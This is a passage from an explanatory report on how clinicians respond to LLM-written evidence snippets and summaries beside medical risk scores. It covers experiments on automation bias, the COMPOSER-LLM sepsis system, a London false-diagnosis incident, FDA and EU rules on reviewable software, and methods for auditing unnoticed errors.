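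$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{believed}) \times P(\text{unchecked}) \times P(\text{acted on})$$

Suppose a system displays 100 false snippets, and clinicians read 80 of them and believe 60. They check six of those 60 against the notes, which leaves 54 unchecked. If one in ten of the unchecked snippets changes a judgement, about five of the original 100 do so. If clinicians checked half of the snippets they believed, the number would fall to three.

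These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured some of the steps, mostly with AI output other than snippets. The formula also omits the possibility that a false snippet misleads a clinician who looks only at the score, which can happen when the system computes the score from the snippets.

### Seven changes of mind

The simulation by McInerney and colleagues tests whether evidence changes a clinician's judgement. Each clinician reviewed a real chart and rated pneumonia, pulmonary edema and cancer as unlikely, somewhat likely or very likely. The system then showed its predicted risks, followed by the evidence, one snippet at a time. At the end, the clinicians reported whether the evidence had changed their original ratings.

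It did so in seven of 58 readings. Four of the changes came in the 39 readings with LLM-written snippets and three in the 19 readings with sentences copied from the notes.

| Evidence the clinician found most useful | Written by | Change in rating | Diagnosis in later notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | LLM | Pneumonia, unlikely to somewhat likely | Pneumonia |
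| Rapid irregular heartbeat, "at risk of pulmonary edema" | LLM | Pulmonary edema, unlikely to somewhat likely | Pulmonary edema |
| X-ray showing pneumonia, probably from inhaled material | LLM | Pneumonia, somewhat to very likely | None of the three |
| History of CLL, a form of leukaemia | LLM | Cancer, unlikely to very likely | None of the three |
| Basal cell skin cancer | Copied | Cancer, unlikely to very likely | Pulmonary edema |
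| Waiting for a "biopsy" | Copied | Cancer, unlikely to somewhat likely | Pulmonary edema |
| Cloudy areas in both lower lungs | Copied | Pneumonia, somewhat to very likely; pulmonary edema, somewhat likely to unlikely | None of the three |

In two cases, the clinician raised the rating of a condition that later notes recorded. The other five changes concerned other conditions. McInerney and colleagues suggest that the system might help clinicians catch more diagnoses, but with some additional false alarms.

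The count of two out of seven probably makes the evidence look worse than it was. CLL is a cancer, so a clinician who learned of it had good reason to rate cancer as very likely. The LLM-extracted labels in the last column may also have missed some diagnoses. Other changes are harder to defend. For example, a patient waiting for a biopsy may well not have cancer.

None of the study's five hallucinated snippets appears in this table, although clinicians had rated three of them useful. This is only slightly reassuring, because few snippets of any kind led to a change. Only four of the 108 LLM-written snippets did, or about one in 27, so five false snippets would most likely have led to none even if they were as persuasive as true ones. The table also lists only the most useful piece of evidence in each case, so a false snippet could have contributed without appearing.

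It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the evidence. After making their first ratings, the clinicians saw the predicted risks and each snippet with its own vote, so these numbers may have changed some ratings. The snippet about the irregular heartbeat also included the LLM's opinion, so the clinician who raised that rating may have responded to the finding, the opinion or both.

Clinicians also differed from one another. One made four of the seven changes in 15 readings, while the other three together made three changes in 43 readings. An average across so few people may therefore not predict well how another doctor will respond.

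The study can't show how often clinicians would have checked the evidence, because the researchers encouraged them not to reopen the notes, although they could. The patients were also unusual because the researchers selected them so that about half would have at least one of the three conditions. On a ward where fewer patients have them, more of the raised ratings would be false alarms.

### An endocrinologist who did not change her or his mind

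*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller test with the opposite result. Its system, REVEAL, predicts whether a patient will develop type 2 diabetes. An LLM reads the patient's last two notes and writes ten predictions with explanations. A smaller model scores how credible each prediction is, and the system takes a majority vote among the highest-scoring ones.

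A senior endocrinologist judged a small set of patients from the same two notes, then judged the patients again after reading REVEAL's explanations. The explanations never changed the endocrinologist's judgement. The paper describes four cases.

| Actual outcome | Endocrinologist | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | High risk | High risk |
| Diabetes | High risk | High risk |
| No diabetes | Low risk | High risk |
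| Diabetes | High risk | Low risk |

Only the last two cases could test whether an explanation would persuade the expert, and in both the expert was right not to be persuaded. In the third, the explanation listed "hypertriglyceridemia", a high level of fats in the blood, as a risk factor but supported it with a glucose reading. The endocrinologist noticed and called the statement inaccurate. In the fourth, the explanation gave little weight to a body mass index (BMI) of 55.7 because it was not much higher than before. The endocrinologist replied that severe obesity should count for more.

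Two disagreements are far too few to support Chaturvedi and colleagues' inference that the explanations "do not exert undue persuasive influence". An expert who gave in half the time would still have a one in four chance of holding firm in both cases. The expert was also a specialist who had just read the same two notes and whose task was to assess the explanations. A doctor with 300 unread notes and only a few minutes would find it much harder to judge them.

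Even this expert may have missed errors. In the first case, the explanation placed a BMI of 33.4 in class 2 obesity, which starts at 35, and the endocrinologist's published comment does not mention the mistake. The mistake would not have changed the judgement, and the comment is only one sentence long, so the endocrinologist may have noticed it but thought it too minor to mention.

### Explanations that should have exposed a bad score

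People often argue that showing evidence lets a clinician recognise and reject a bad score. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

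The trade publication The Hospitalist describes the design. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with an AI model's ratings and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. For 226 clinicians, the ratings came with an explanation, a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. The other 231 saw only the ratings. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) notes that three of the six AI cases used deliberately biased models. One model rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

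| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, ratings only | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, ratings only | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points. Adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without explanations, most of the loss was in specificity, so clinicians were mainly accepting diagnoses that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

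These figures also give a rough estimate of how reliable a model must be to help on average. The loss from biased predictions would cancel out the gain from good ones if about a third of predictions were biased, or about a fifth if clinicians saw no heat maps. A real model would probably be biased less often than this, but the average could still hide serious harm to one group, such as patients over 80.

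In the terms used for snippets, these heat maps were faithful but implausible. A sentence may be easier to interpret than colours on an X-ray. Jabbour pointed out, according to Malcom and Smith, that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. But wording can also make a bias harder to see. "Aged 84" would look like a sensible reason to suspect pneumonia, because old age does raise the risk, and readers would not learn from it that the model ignored everything else.

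A heat map also cannot contain a made-up finding, so the experiment tests whether clinicians notice bad reasons for a score but not whether they notice false statements about the patient.

Heat maps may add little to an AI prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. If heat maps barely affect decisions, their failure to protect clinicians from a biased model is weaker evidence about what a persuasive written snippet would do.

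### Errors in drafts that doctors sent to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages, some containing errors, and observed whether they corrected the errors before sending the replies. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, according to epocrates. Between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 75% considered the drafts safe. These figures fit a sample of about 20 physicians, so the exact rates are uncertain.

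PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the erroneous messages. They sent a much smaller share unedited, so for roughly a quarter of the erroneous messages, a physician must have changed the draft but left the error in place. An edit therefore does not show that the physician checked the facts, which matters for how hospitals monitor such tools.

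Doctors reading snippets could do worse than this, because glancing at a list under a score involves no step like sending a message, where a doctor clearly takes responsibility for the text. They could also do better, because an error is easier to notice in a one-line snippet than in a reply that can run to several paragraphs.

Clinicians may ignore AI text, in which case its errors do no direct harm. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals at a large New York health system through audit logs and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that use was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always edited the drafts before sending them.

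Doctors probably ignore snippets less often than they ignore drafted replies. They can write a short reply faster than they can fix a long draft, but reading a snippet takes only a few seconds and the alternative is to search the record. The near-universal edits are also weaker evidence of checking than they seem, because many edited drafts in the Biro study still contained the error.

### Chat advice with planted errors

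The trial that covers most of the path took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes it as a single-blind randomised trial. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group received error-free suggestions, and the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's suggestions.

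About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, and those given flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, these physicians scored 14 percentage points below the control group's 84.9% and named the correct top diagnosis less often, by 18.3 points.

The 14-point difference in AI-Rx measures the effect of errors in the AI advice. The paper describes it as a reduction caused by exposure to AI, but the control group also had AI advice. Because the trial had no group without AI, it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

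Physicians who read the errors probably lost more than 14 points. If the errors affected only the 70% who consulted the suggestions, those physicians would have lost an average of about 20 points. The registration, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies errors in only some cases, so the loss in those cases was presumably even larger.

The physicians also had advantages that users of a risk display would lack. A short description contained everything known about each fictitious patient, so they could check the advice against the facts without opening another document. They had also recently taken a course that should have made them more critical. According to the trial's protocol, conditions such as long shifts and reduced vigilance may encourage uncritical acceptance, and a survey experiment does not reproduce these.

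But the advice also probably had more influence than a snippet would. An LLM's suggestion can include a diagnosis and the reasoning for it, while a false snippet gives one finding, often among several true ones. A doctor who reads that Mrs Hale choked yesterday still has to decide what it means.

### The case for showing evidence anyway

Clinicians make many mistakes without AI. In Jabbour's study, their accuracy was 73% before they saw any prediction. McInerney and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors cause about 795,000 serious harms a year in the United States. Some of these errors happen because nobody found the relevant note.

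Snippets could help with that problem. In the simulation, all three versions of the system showed clinicians useful evidence that they did not remember seeing in their own review of the chart. Withholding every snippet because some are false would also withhold this evidence. The right comparison is therefore with clinicians who have the same few minutes and no snippets, and the harm from false snippets should be weighed against the findings those clinicians would miss.

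There is some evidence that explanations can help lay people reject bad predictions. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. When their first answer and the AI's prediction were both wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved their judgements to the correct answer. The paper suggests that explanations made people reflect on their own decisions. Clinicians might respond the same way, although the faulty heat maps in Jabbour's study had little such effect.

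Studies that give only correct advice do not test whether clinicians notice wrong evidence and act on it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the improvement named in its title, but all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct, and the paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair participants' performance. In such a study, a display that makes people more willing to accept advice will improve accuracy whether or not it helps them judge when to accept it.

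### Source links and the decision to check

McInerney and colleagues found five false snippets. A clinician could have spotted four of them in seconds by following a link to the right line in the source note. The fifth, an inferred history of heart failure, would take longer to check because no single line contradicts it.

Clinicians sometimes catch errors by tracing them to the source. Tandon (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals*, interviewed 12 health professionals about their experiences with AI. One physician described a system that suggested acute kidney failure because of a high creatinine level. He looked up the result and found it belonged to an earlier admission. Another traced a misleading suggestion to text that someone had copied forward from a previous visit and never corrected.

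These accounts show that checking can work, but not how often people check. Tandon recruited participants through personal referrals and analysed the interviews alone. More importantly, people can only describe the errors they caught, so a physician who unknowingly accepted an old creatinine result would not report it.

The second physician's case also shows a limit of linking a snippet to its source note. If the note repeats an outdated finding as current, it will seem to confirm the snippet. The physician needed knowledge of the patient to recognise that the text was old.

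The results are more favourable for dictated notes. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. So people can be very good at correcting a machine's text when that is their job. The review also describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Someone who has just seen the patient can check a draft against their own memory, but a doctor reading a snippet from a six-year-old note usually has no memory of the visit.

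The benefit of links depends mainly on how often clinicians open them. If clinicians opened links for a random 10% of snippets and recognised every error, they would still miss 90% of the false snippets. They probably check what surprises them, so they would tend to miss plausible errors. Automatic checkers may miss these too. If so, the two safeguards would miss many of the same snippets, and together they would catch fewer errors than their separate detection rates suggest.

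Hospitals could measure this at little cost. The New York study used audit logs to count how often professionals used AI drafts, and a display could similarly log each time someone opens a source. The useful figure would be the share of false snippets whose sources clinicians opened before making a decision, because the overall rate of opening sources could be high even if clinicians mostly checked true snippets.

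### What carries over to a snippet beside a score

| What clinicians saw | Step tested | Main difference from a false snippet beside a score |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets and predicted risks | Change of judgement | Only five snippets were false, and none was planted |
| Explanations of diabetes risk | Change of judgement | One specialist, who had already read the notes |
| Heat maps on chest X-rays | Rejecting a bad score | The explanation was a picture and contained no false finding |
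| Draft replies to patients | Checking | The task was to send a message, not make a diagnosis |
| Chat advice with planted errors | Reading, belief and change of judgement | The advice was longer, and all the patient's facts were at hand |

The result most likely to carry over to snippets is that clinicians don't always notice errors they have the chance to catch. It held for X-rays and messages, and in the chat trial errors lowered performance even among physicians with AI training. These tasks have little in common except that a clinician was expected to catch the machine's mistakes, so snippets are probably not a complete exception.

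These effect sizes do not carry over to tools with different error rates. The drops of 11 points from biased predictions and 14 from flawed advice depend on how many errors the researchers planted as well as how clinicians responded. Half of the AI cases in Jabbour's study used a biased model. If 5% of snippets are false and most have little bearing on the diagnosis, the average effect on accuracy will be much smaller, even if each important false snippet is as misleading as a planted error.

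A low error rate could also make each error more dangerous. A clinician who finds 19 out of 20 snippets accurate has good reason to stop checking, and may then accept the one that is wrong. An hour-long experiment with many errors probably can't capture this effect, because such trust would take weeks to build.

### A trial with true and false snippets

The best way to measure the danger would be a randomised trial that places false snippets beside both right and wrong risk scores. Clinicians would diagnose patients from real, lengthy records under time pressure. A score is right if it is high for a patient who has the disease or low for one who doesn't.

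| | Right score | Wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| **All snippets true** | How much the display helps when it works | Whether true evidence exposes a bad score or makes it more convincing |
| **One important snippet false** | Whether a false finding spoils a good score | How much harm the two errors do together |

Each patient should appear in all four versions, each shown to different clinicians, so that an unusually hard case does not distort the comparison. The false snippets should resemble real errors, such as an old lesion described as current or a suspected disease reported as a diagnosis. Some should be falsely reassuring, since most of the known examples exaggerate the patient's illness. The notes must contain enough information to expose every error, because otherwise clinicians could catch some errors only by guessing.

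The trial would also need a group that sees only the score, to show what the snippets add, and a group that sees no AI output, which the trial in Pakistan lacked. Within the groups that see snippets, researchers could give half of the clinicians source links and log every click. They should also ask clinicians afterwards which findings influenced them, because a clinician can reach the right diagnosis while believing a false statement about the patient.

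Such a trial would be feasible. Suppose a false snippet lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%. Researchers would need about 325 judgements in each of the two conditions they compare to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level. Testing all four combinations would take about 1,300 judgements, or roughly 110 clinicians reading 12 cases each. The real number would be higher, because judgements by the same clinician tend to be similar and the extra groups would need judgements too. Testing whether a false snippet lowers accuracy more beside a wrong score than beside a right one would take about twice as many judgements per condition, if that difference were also 10 points.

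The four results would apply differently depending on whether a system produces the score or the snippets first. If the score comes first, a false snippet can appear beside a right or a wrong score. If the system computes the score from the snippets, a false snippet tends to come with a wrong score, as with Mr Dunn's invented choking episode. A clinician would then see a score and a snippet that seem to support each other, although both come from the same mistake. To estimate a system's overall effect, a hospital would therefore have to weight the four results by how often the system produces each combination of snippet and score.

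## Hospital systems, reported incidents and rules on reviewable evidence

UC San Diego has built COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis predictor that uses an LLM to analyze the notes when the first risk score is inconclusive. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but automatic sepsis alerts are often false alarms. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* and test it on patients from two emergency departments.

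### How the notes change a sepsis alert

COMPOSER, a neural network, estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. It uses structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. If the score is above 0.75, the system alerts a nurse without consulting the LLM. If the score is below 0.5, the system sends no alert. For scores in between, the LLM Mixtral 8x7B searches the notes for evidence.

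The LLM answers a separate question about each of 51 signs and symptoms, such as fever, chest pain and low urine output. For each one, a search finds the five most relevant passages in the notes, and the LLM returns "Yes" or "No" with a short justification. It does this three times, and the majority answer is final.

A calculator then uses the answers to rank 19 conditions: severe sepsis and 18 others that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. For a condition $D$ and the signs $s_1, \dots, s_M$ associated with it, the probability is

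$$P(D \mid s_1, \dots, s_M) = \frac{P(D)\prod_{i=1}^{M} P(s_i \mid D)}{P(s_1, \dots, s_M)}$$

Here $P(D)$ is how common the condition is, and $P(s_i \mid D)$ is how often patients with the condition have that sign. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the LLM also answers yes to "suspicion of bacterial infection".

A false extraction can therefore change the alert. Suppose the calculator assumes that 60% of patients with sepsis have a fever, but only 10% of those with heart failure. An invented fever then multiplies the odds of sepsis relative to heart failure by six, which may be enough to move sepsis into the top five. A wrong "No" to the question about bacterial infection matters even more, because it blocks the alert whatever the ranking.

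The justifications do not affect the calculator's output, because it uses only the yes-or-no answers. Shashikumar and colleagues present them as a way to make the system transparent to clinicians, but the prompt does not require the LLM to quote the note or link to it. The LLM writes three justifications for each sign, and the paper does not explain which one a clinician would see.

Running the LLM three times and taking the majority answer protects against random errors. If each run were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. But an LLM that misreads "R/O sepsis" once will probably misread it again, and the majority vote would then keep the mistake.

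The paper's main text gives no figure for how often the extracted answers were correct. The closest thing to a check is a review of 50 false alarms, in which two physicians on the team judged whether a bacterial infection had been suspected at the time. They agreed that one had been suspected in 31 cases. The abstract describes these patients as having bacterial infections, although the reviewers judged only whether an infection had been suspected.

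In 18 of the 50 cases, neither physician found a suspicion of infection. For any of these patients with a score between 0.5 and 0.75, the LLM must have answered yes to nearly the same question. So up to 18 of the 50 alarms may have involved a false extraction. The true number could be much lower, because some of these patients may have scored above 0.75, where the LLM isn't used. The paper doesn't separate the patients in these two score ranges.

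### What the sepsis results count

Shashikumar and colleagues tested the system on past patients from October to December 2023 and then on new patients in May and June 2024. Each cell gives the result for past patients first, then for new ones.

| Version | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were correct | False alarms per day in a 20-bed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9%, 70.8% | 22.6%, 25.1% | 17.8, 16.3 |
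| With the LLM, scoring sepsis only | 72.1%, 70.5% | 31.9%, 36.3% | 10.1, 9.6 |
| With the LLM, ranking 19 conditions | 72.1%, 70.8% | 52.9%, 58.2% | 4.2, 4.1 |

By these figures, the full system finds about as many septic patients as COMPOSER alone, with a quarter as many false alarms. A version that asked the LLM whether the patient had sepsis did much worse, flagging 34.4% of the septic patients, and only 35.1% of its alerts were correct. This supports using the LLM to find facts rather than to make the diagnosis.

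The improvement is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers used a looser rule for counting true alarms than for counting false ones. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis was ranked first. Suppose a patient without sepsis has it ranked third, and the LLM reports a suspicion of infection. The system would alert a nurse, but by the paper's description the study would not count this as a false alarm. The rule does not seem to affect the version that scores only sepsis, which had a much smaller improvement over COMPOSER.

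The study also left out patients whose score never exceeded 0.5. A septic patient whom COMPOSER scored at 0.3 throughout does not count as missed, so the system would flag a smaller share of all septic patients than the table shows.

Some of the LLM's contribution may come from doctors' existing suspicions. A patient counted as septic only if doctors had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, and the LLM searched those doctors' notes for a suspicion of infection. An alert is less useful to a doctor who already suspects the problem. The LLM still seemed to help among past patients for whom doctors had already ordered both, where the share of correct alerts rose from 55.4% to 80.1%, although this comparison presumably used the same counting rule.

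The 2024 test ran in silent mode, so the system computed alerts but no clinician saw them. Shashikumar and colleagues compared the alerts with patients' outcomes but did not report how many extractions were false. Clinicians could not report false justifications either, because they never saw them. An earlier project at the same hospitals linked COMPOSER to a 17% relative reduction in sepsis deaths, but that version did not use an LLM.

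### Chart summaries and their sources

Hospitals have published more about LLM-written summaries of patients' charts, and some of these tools now show their sources. The Stanford pilot's tool, for example, linked each statement to a note. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes a tool whose summaries contained future dates, invented values and mistakes about the status of tasks. Its developers revised the prompt and now show the underlying data with every summary. They also found that longer summaries seemed more complete and helpful but were not necessarily more accurate, so users' approval is an unreliable way to detect errors.

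*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a research pilot for patients with heart failure. In the pilot, an LLM answers a fixed list of questions about the disease and links key details to the source documents. Physicians who relied on the summaries tended to review charts faster without losing accuracy. Displaying snippets is meant to provide the same benefit, but a physician who opens fewer notes also has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

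At UC San Diego, Kahl and colleagues tested a summary tool from the record vendor Epic. Physicians rated 208 summaries and wrote comments on only some of them. Five comments mentioned hallucinated or erroneous information, but an error rate can't be calculated from them because the paper does not report how many summaries the physicians generated in total. No reviewer systematically compared the summaries with the notes.

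The way users report errors also affects what a vendor learns. Epic required a positive or negative rating with each piece of feedback, and 133 of the 208 ratings were positive. Some positively rated summaries also received critical comments, so the ratings alone would have missed those problems. Written reports can be unclear too. Kahl and colleagues write in their table that the summary understated the severity of the patient's narrowed heart valve, but in their discussion they write that the summary exaggerated it.

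Epic is expanding the tool nationally and presumably holds ratings from many hospitals, but the paper includes only those from UC San Diego. The paper also has no data on how often physicians opened the original notes to check a summary. Kahl and colleagues suggest that doctors may need access to the source data and point out that a physician who acts on a false summary would be liable.

Studies of AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, have a similar gap. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). They rated how much harm each error could cause if left uncorrected, which is more informative than a count of errors. The project also used the vendor's figure for how much of the text physicians edited, but the experiment with drafted replies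 to patients showed that doctors can edit a text and still leave an error in it.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) searches users' comments for safety risks. It groups similar comments and has an LLM summarise each group. One summary, headed "Critical Missing Details", covers both omitted diagnoses and examination findings and fabricated information. Omissions and fabrications need different remedies, so a hospital would have to go back to the individual comments to count each.

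Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays. For half of them, GPT-4o-mini drafted the discharge summary, and a clinician had to review the draft before signing it. Because the study has a comparison group, researchers can learn more than they could from comments alone, by comparing errors in the signed summaries with and without AI.

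### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-20s was invited to a diabetic eye screening in London, although he had never had diabetes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) traced the likely cause to a summary in his medical record written by Annie, Anima Health's AI tool for helping doctors' practices process incoming documents.

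The summary appeared in his record around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease, and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. It also listed medications and doses. According to the patient and other records that Nolan reviewed, none of this was true. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

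The address looks like placeholder text from a sample document, so the tool may have received or produced something unrelated to the tonsillitis rather than misread a real letter. This is a guess, because the article contains no technical explanation and Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that a member of staff reviewed the summary, noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. He called it a "one-off case of human error" and stressed that Annie only suggests a summary and codes, and that a person must review every document before filing it.

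The eye screening invitation presumably resulted from the false diagnosis. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and she or he and the patient found the AI-written entry when they went through the record. The article reports no treatment based on the summary, so the known harm was small. The patient was well placed to recognise the mistake, but another NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not have known that anything was wrong.

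The reviewer spotted the error, but the correction never reached the record. Experiments on clinicians' reliance rarely test this kind of failure in human review. A log would have shown that a person had opened and saved the summary, so the check would have looked successful.

The false summary is also much harder to catch once it is in the record. A risk model could use the diabetes diagnosis like any other data, and an LLM could write "history of type 2 diabetes" as evidence for the score. A checker such as VeriFact could pass that snippet because it is grounded in the record, and a link to the source would lead the doctor to the false summary.

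Annie was registered in the UK as a Class I medical device, the category for low-risk products, and Nolan reports that Anima Health was seeking the stricter Class 2a. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that the UK regulator does not treat software as a medical device if it only transcribes speech, but may if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment. So the rules that apply can depend heavily on how a vendor describes its product.

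### The US test for reviewable software

A US law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, which Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, summarise:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices and tests.
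2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails the test can still be legal, but it is a medical device and the device rules apply. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this revision on January 6, 2026 and reissued it with small corrections on January 29.

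FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the medical information the software uses and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should include relevant information about the patient and indicate what is missing or unexpected. Clinicians should be able to understand how the software's logic applied to that patient.

Software that supports urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. Before the 2026 revision, FDA treated urgency as part of the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and notes that FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

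FDA's examples show how this works for risk scores.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
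| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Device |
| Analyses patient information and raises an alarm for sepsis | Device |

In the examples where FDA does not intend to enforce the rules, the software fails the third criterion because it gives a single specific output. FDA makes an exception when only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

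COMPOSER-LLM would fall under the sepsis example no matter how good its justifications were. A score for Mrs Hale's pneumonia in intensive care would probably count as urgent too. A long-term diabetes risk score with LLM-written evidence is more likely to qualify for the exception, so the fourth criterion matters most for tools like that.

The FDA judges urgency by the software's intended use, not by how busy its users are. In its examples of acceptable software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time" to understand the basis for the recommendations. An emergency physician with a few minutes to read a long chart may not have that time, even if the decision is not urgent.

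### Whether a false or unfaithful snippet could pass

A product that sometimes shows a hallucinated snippet could probably still meet the fourth criterion. The law refers to what the software is intended to do, and neither the law nor the guidance sets a maximum error rate for statements about a patient. If each snippet linked to its source note, a developer could reasonably argue that clinicians can review the evidence and reject what is false.

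The argument is much weaker without links to the source notes. Suppose a display shows "Choked while drinking yesterday" as the main reason for Mr Dunn's pneumonia score. The snippet is faithful to the prediction but false, and a doctor who can't find the source has no practical way to discover the error.

An unfaithful snippet conflicts more directly with the wording, because a finding that did not affect the score is not part of its basis. In an FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because clinicians have no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". By that standard, an explanation from an LLM that is given only the score and guesses at the reasons should not be enough, even if everything it writes is in the notes.

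Such a display could easily appear to comply. FDA does not prescribe a test of whether the displayed reasons influenced the output, such as removing a finding and recomputing the score. It says developers may need usability testing, but this would mostly show whether clinicians find the reasons clear and useful.

The mammogram example also fails because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information from the medical record the software considers. Describing the input only as "the patient's notes" may therefore be too vague. In a system like that of McInerney and colleagues, a useful disclosure would include the questions the LLM answers, the snippets it writes and the notes they come from. A short ranked list with links fits FDA's recommendation to put the most relevant information first and make further detail available.

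The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, give users enough information to interpret the output, and make it possible for people to oversee the system and stay aware of automation bias. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the start of these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, which normally include medical devices. These duties should help if people can carry them out, but Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) argues in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that no validated test yet measures whether clinicians have the skills to judge AI output,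 such as recognising a hallucination.

### How many errors go unnoticed

The London error was noticed because it led to a letter that made no sense to the patient. A false snippet beside a risk score might lead only to an extra scan or a slightly different diagnosis, and nobody would have a reason to look for the cause. Incident reports therefore can't show how common such errors are. Noble may be right that the error was a one-off, but the practice could establish that only by comparing a sample of its other AI-written summaries with the original documents.

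Complaints are also a poor way to compare hospitals. A hospital with 20 reports of false snippets may have a worse tool than one with two, or its staff may check more often. A fall in reports could mean that the tool has improved or that users have stopped checking.

Hospitals could estimate the number of unnoticed errors by combining users' reports with an independent audit. Suppose users report 10 false snippets out of 1,000. An auditor who has not seen the reports checks the same 1,000 and finds 40 false ones, including 8 that users had reported. Users therefore caught about 8 in 40, or 20%. If that rate holds for all the false snippets, the 10 reported ones imply a total of about 50. In general, with $n_1$ errors reported by users, $n_2$ found by the auditor and $m$ found by both, the estimated total is

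$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

This assumes that users and the auditor miss errors independently. But both will probably miss the errors that look most plausible, so the true total would be higher than 50. The auditor should therefore compare every snippet with its source note, whether or not it looks suspicious.

A smaller audit would still be useful. If a hospital checked 300 randomly chosen snippets against their notes and found none false, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all displayed snippets were false. The sample would have to come from everything the system displayed, not just the snippets that users chose to comment on.
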